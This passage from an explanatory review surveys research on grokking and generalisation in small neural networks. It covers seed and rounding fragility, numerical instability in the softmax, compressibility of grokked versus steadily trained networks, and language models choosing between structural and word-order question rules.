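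The network size at which the two times crossed tracked the size at which all ten seeds showed a delay, but with a consistent offset. Song and Ye then extended their formulas to larger datasets and predicted that above a modulus of about 168, no size of network would show a delay in every seed. None of the sizes they tried at moduli 197 and 199 did. This prediction about timing is useful, but they measured the speed of generalisation without explaining it.

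### The same seed with a different outcome

Whether a run generalises can also depend on details that people don't normally record. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, July 2026) reports on a transformer with 11,856 parameters, small enough to retrain hundreds of times. A run counted as a success if the model solved at least 70% of unseen problems. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and the seed changed the choice and order of the training problems.

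Success depended heavily on the amount of data. One task was to compute a·b + c·d modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible problems. None of ten runs succeeded with about 8% of the problems, four did with 20%, and all ten did with 30%. The threshold was lower with smaller moduli, but it hardly changed when Ootani replaced the formula with (a + b)(c + d).

Splitting the task in two made much better use of the data. A single network trained on 160 examples of the full problem never succeeded, even when it also learned to write out the intermediate steps. Two networks, one trained on 80 multiplications and the other on 80 additions, solved the full problem when combined in all ten runs at the better of two weight decays. The 160 full problems cover 1.6% of the possible problems, while 80 additions cover 80% of the possible pairs of digits. Some of the addition networks had mostly memorised their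 pairs, so success on the full task did not always mean that both networks had learned a rule.

On simple addition modulo 10, the success rate was 20% without weight decay, 90% with a weight decay of 0.1 and 0% with 1.0. These results are still consistent with the prediction that the critical size doesn't depend on weight decay. Ootani stopped the runs after at most 1,500 epochs, so those with weak decay may just have needed more time, and at 1.0 the networks learned almost nothing.

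The most striking results come from changing only the rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the same numbers added in a different order can give a slightly different total. Using more processor threads changes the order, and so does moving from an ordinary processor (CPU) to a graphics processor (GPU). Ootani repeated the addition runs with the same seeds and made only these changes:

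| Change | Successes before | Successes after | Runs with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thread to four | 74 of 300 | 81 of 300 | 49 |
| CPU to GPU | 86 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 19 |

The overall rates barely moved, but one seed went from 80% accuracy to zero and another from 25% to 100%. The number of changed outcomes depends somewhat on the choice of a 70% threshold. Thresholds between 60% and 80% gave 45 to 62 changed outcomes for the threads and 8 to 23 for the processors.

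Such a pair of runs must be almost identical at first, so a training map would give both the same early labels. Those labels could not show which run would generalise, though the map might show where the two separated. The results may not carry over to larger networks, where rounding errors could average out. They are also more relevant to whether a network generalises than to how long it takes to do so after fitting the training data, because training accuracy was never far ahead of test accuracy in the runs that Ootani plotted.

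The order of the examples can also matter. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) trained networks on the same 0.3% of the problems in arithmetic modulo 9,973, with the same amount of computation but four ways of ordering the examples. The results on unseen problems differed qualitatively.

### When rounding stops learning

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that rounding explains why networks without weight decay often fail to grok. A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. When the correct score is more than about 16 above all the others, the other exponentials are too small to change the sum in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct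 score. If this happens for most training examples, learning stops.

The scores grow that large because, once every training answer is right, multiplying all the scores by the same factor above 1 lowers the loss without changing any answer. In a simple network with L layers and no biases, multiplying the weights by c multiplies the scores by c^L, so making the weights 10% larger in a three-layer network raises the scores by about a third. Prieto and colleagues found that, after the network had fitted the training data, updates to the output layers pointed mostly in the direction that scales up the scores. They attribute the delay in generalisation to this growth, and argue that the rounding error can make the delay permanent.

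They tested both parts by intervening. Replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly let networks generalise without weight decay on modular addition, sparse parity and a small set of MNIST digits, while their weight norms rose. Removing the part of each gradient that points along the current weights let a network reach perfect test accuracy on modular arithmetic within 400 iterations, with no initial period of memorisation. Setting the gradient for the correct answer to zero stopped generalisation much as the rounding error did.

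This is better evidence about the cause of a delay than any regression on time spent in states. It also suggests another role for weight decay, which counteracts the growth in scores. But it doesn't replace the efficiency account, because removing an obstacle doesn't explain why the remaining updates lead to a general rule rather than another way of memorising.

Rounding errors can also create events that look like stages of training. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied the repeated loss spikes that occur in long runs without weight decay. When the gradient for the correct answer vanishes, small gradients for the wrong answers remain, and the output weights begin to drift. Eventually the gradient for the correct answer returns for some examples. By then the optimiser has adapted to tiny gradients, so it makes an update about 50 times larger than the previous one,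 and the loss jumps to the level of guessing. Computing just the loss in 64-bit arithmetic was enough to remove the spikes.

On division modulo 97, test accuracy jumped at each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the spikes help by moving the network to a different region of the loss landscape, but the fact that the jumps and spikes coincide doesn't prove this. A hidden Markov model fitted to such a run would probably have separate states for the slow drift and the spike. Those states would be real and recurring, but they would exist only because of the number format.

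### Does the route leave a trace?

If grokking and ordinary learning end with the same network, the path affects only how long training takes. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Grokking vs. Learning* by scaling the initial weights by different factors while keeping the data, architecture and weight decay the same. Larger initial weights produced grokking, and smaller ones produced steady learning, in which test accuracy improved soon after training accuracy.

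The two tasks were addition modulo 113 and classifying small grids of magnetic spins as ordered or disordered, which is much like classifying black-and-white images. Networks learned the same features whether they grokked or learned steadily. On the magnetic task, the neurons in the final layer tracked the energy of the grid. On addition, most neurons responded to a single frequency. A measure of how concentrated a neuron's response is, which is about 0.5 for a neuron tuned to one frequency, averaged 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning.

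The networks differed in how compactly they stored these features. Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero, a growing share at a time, and calculated:

compressibility = 1 / (1 − average accuracy over all shares removed)

A network that kept perfect accuracy until it had lost 80% of its weights, and then got everything wrong, would score 5 on compressibility. On addition, steadily trained networks became more compressible as the initial weights got smaller, while the grokked networks all scored about the same. In an extreme case with stronger weight decay, removing 95% of a steadily trained network's weights lowered its accuracy by 5%. However, its neurons were much less tuned to single frequencies, so the description "the same features" no longer fits it well.

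The difference in compressibility also did not hold in every setting. It disappeared on addition when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, and the magnetic task showed no clear pattern. Compressibility was unrelated to test loss or to the local learning coefficient. The route can therefore leave differences in the weights that are a poor guide to how well the network generalises. A training map might easily separate the two groups by their norms, even though they had learned to do the same thing.

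### Runs that learn different rules

Training runs that look the same can also produce models that follow different rules. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A simpler rule is to move the first auxiliary verb, which produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Every question in the training data fit both rules. On test sentences where the two rules give different questions, a model that uses sentence structure scores 100% and one that uses word order scores 0%.

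All 50 seeds got perfect scores on ordinary test questions. The rule they learned depended largely on other sentences, which the models only had to copy. When none of these sentences had a clause in the middle, like "that can swim" above, no seed learned the structural rule. When all of them did, most seeds learned it. With a mixture, some seeds settled on one rule, some on the other, and some kept switching between them.

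What the models learned also depended on how many different structures the copied sentences had. With fewer than 5, the models memorised those structures. With 5 to 20 they were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably learned the structural rule.

Runs commit to a rule at different steps. When the data consistently favoured one rule, models adopted it early and without a gradual transition. When the data were mixed, the structural rule could take over long after ordinary test scores had levelled off, and some runs had still not settled when training ended at step 300,000. Qin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and found that the runs with stable generalisation scores were those that had committed to a rule. Training loss and ordinary accuracy were steady in all the runs, so neither could show when a run committed.

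The two peaks that Zhao and colleagues found in grammatical generalisation come from this kind of split. When 10% of the copied sentences favoured the structural rule, some of their 80 seeds scored near zero and others scored 80% to 100%. For the multiple-choice questions, they retrained a half-billion-parameter language model 80 times, resetting its final layers each time. The training losses formed one smooth cluster, so the two peaks were visible only in the test results.

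A fork in a training map could correspond to a split of this kind, as Hu and colleagues suggested for the MultiBERTs, but checking this would require testing which rule each finished model uses. Even a close match would not show that the states caused a model to use one rule over another. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), for example, found attention patterns that predicted whether a model would use the structural rule, although causal tests suggested that the same patterns suppressed that rule.

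### What an explanation has to supply

A good explanation of generalisation should describe a mechanism, predict what happens in a new setting, and survive an intervention. By these standards the accounts compare as follows:

| Account | Mechanism | Prediction in a new setting | Successful intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training maps | No | Partly: maps of smaller language models set a failed run apart | No: nobody has moved a run between fitted states |
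| Circuit efficiency | Yes, with weight decay | Yes: networks lose the rule below a critical data size | Yes: removing training data |
| Numerical instability | Yes, for delays and for failures without weight decay | Partly: the same remedy works on several tasks | Yes: changing the softmax or the gradient |
| Race between memorising and generalising | Partly: the speeds are measured, not explained | Yes: no consistent delay at larger moduli | Partly: changing the network's size |
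| Structure of the training sentences | Partly: a plausible reason, not traced inside the network | Partly: a similar effect in a second grammar task | Yes: changing the sentences |

Circuit efficiency is the best explanation overall because it predicted ungrokking before anyone had reported it. It mainly explains whether a network generalises, while numerical instability better explains when. The experiments on sentence structure give the clearest evidence about which rule a network adopts. Training maps score poorly partly because they are meant to describe runs, but the comparison shows how much more is needed to explain generalisation.

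None of these accounts fully explains why the chosen rule works on new data. For modular addition, the rule works because rotations round a circle follow the same arithmetic as the task, so it gives the right answer for every pair. For the questions, both rules fit the training examples equally well, and only English grammar makes one of them correct. English grammar lies outside the network, so even a complete record of the network's training could not explain why that rule is correct.
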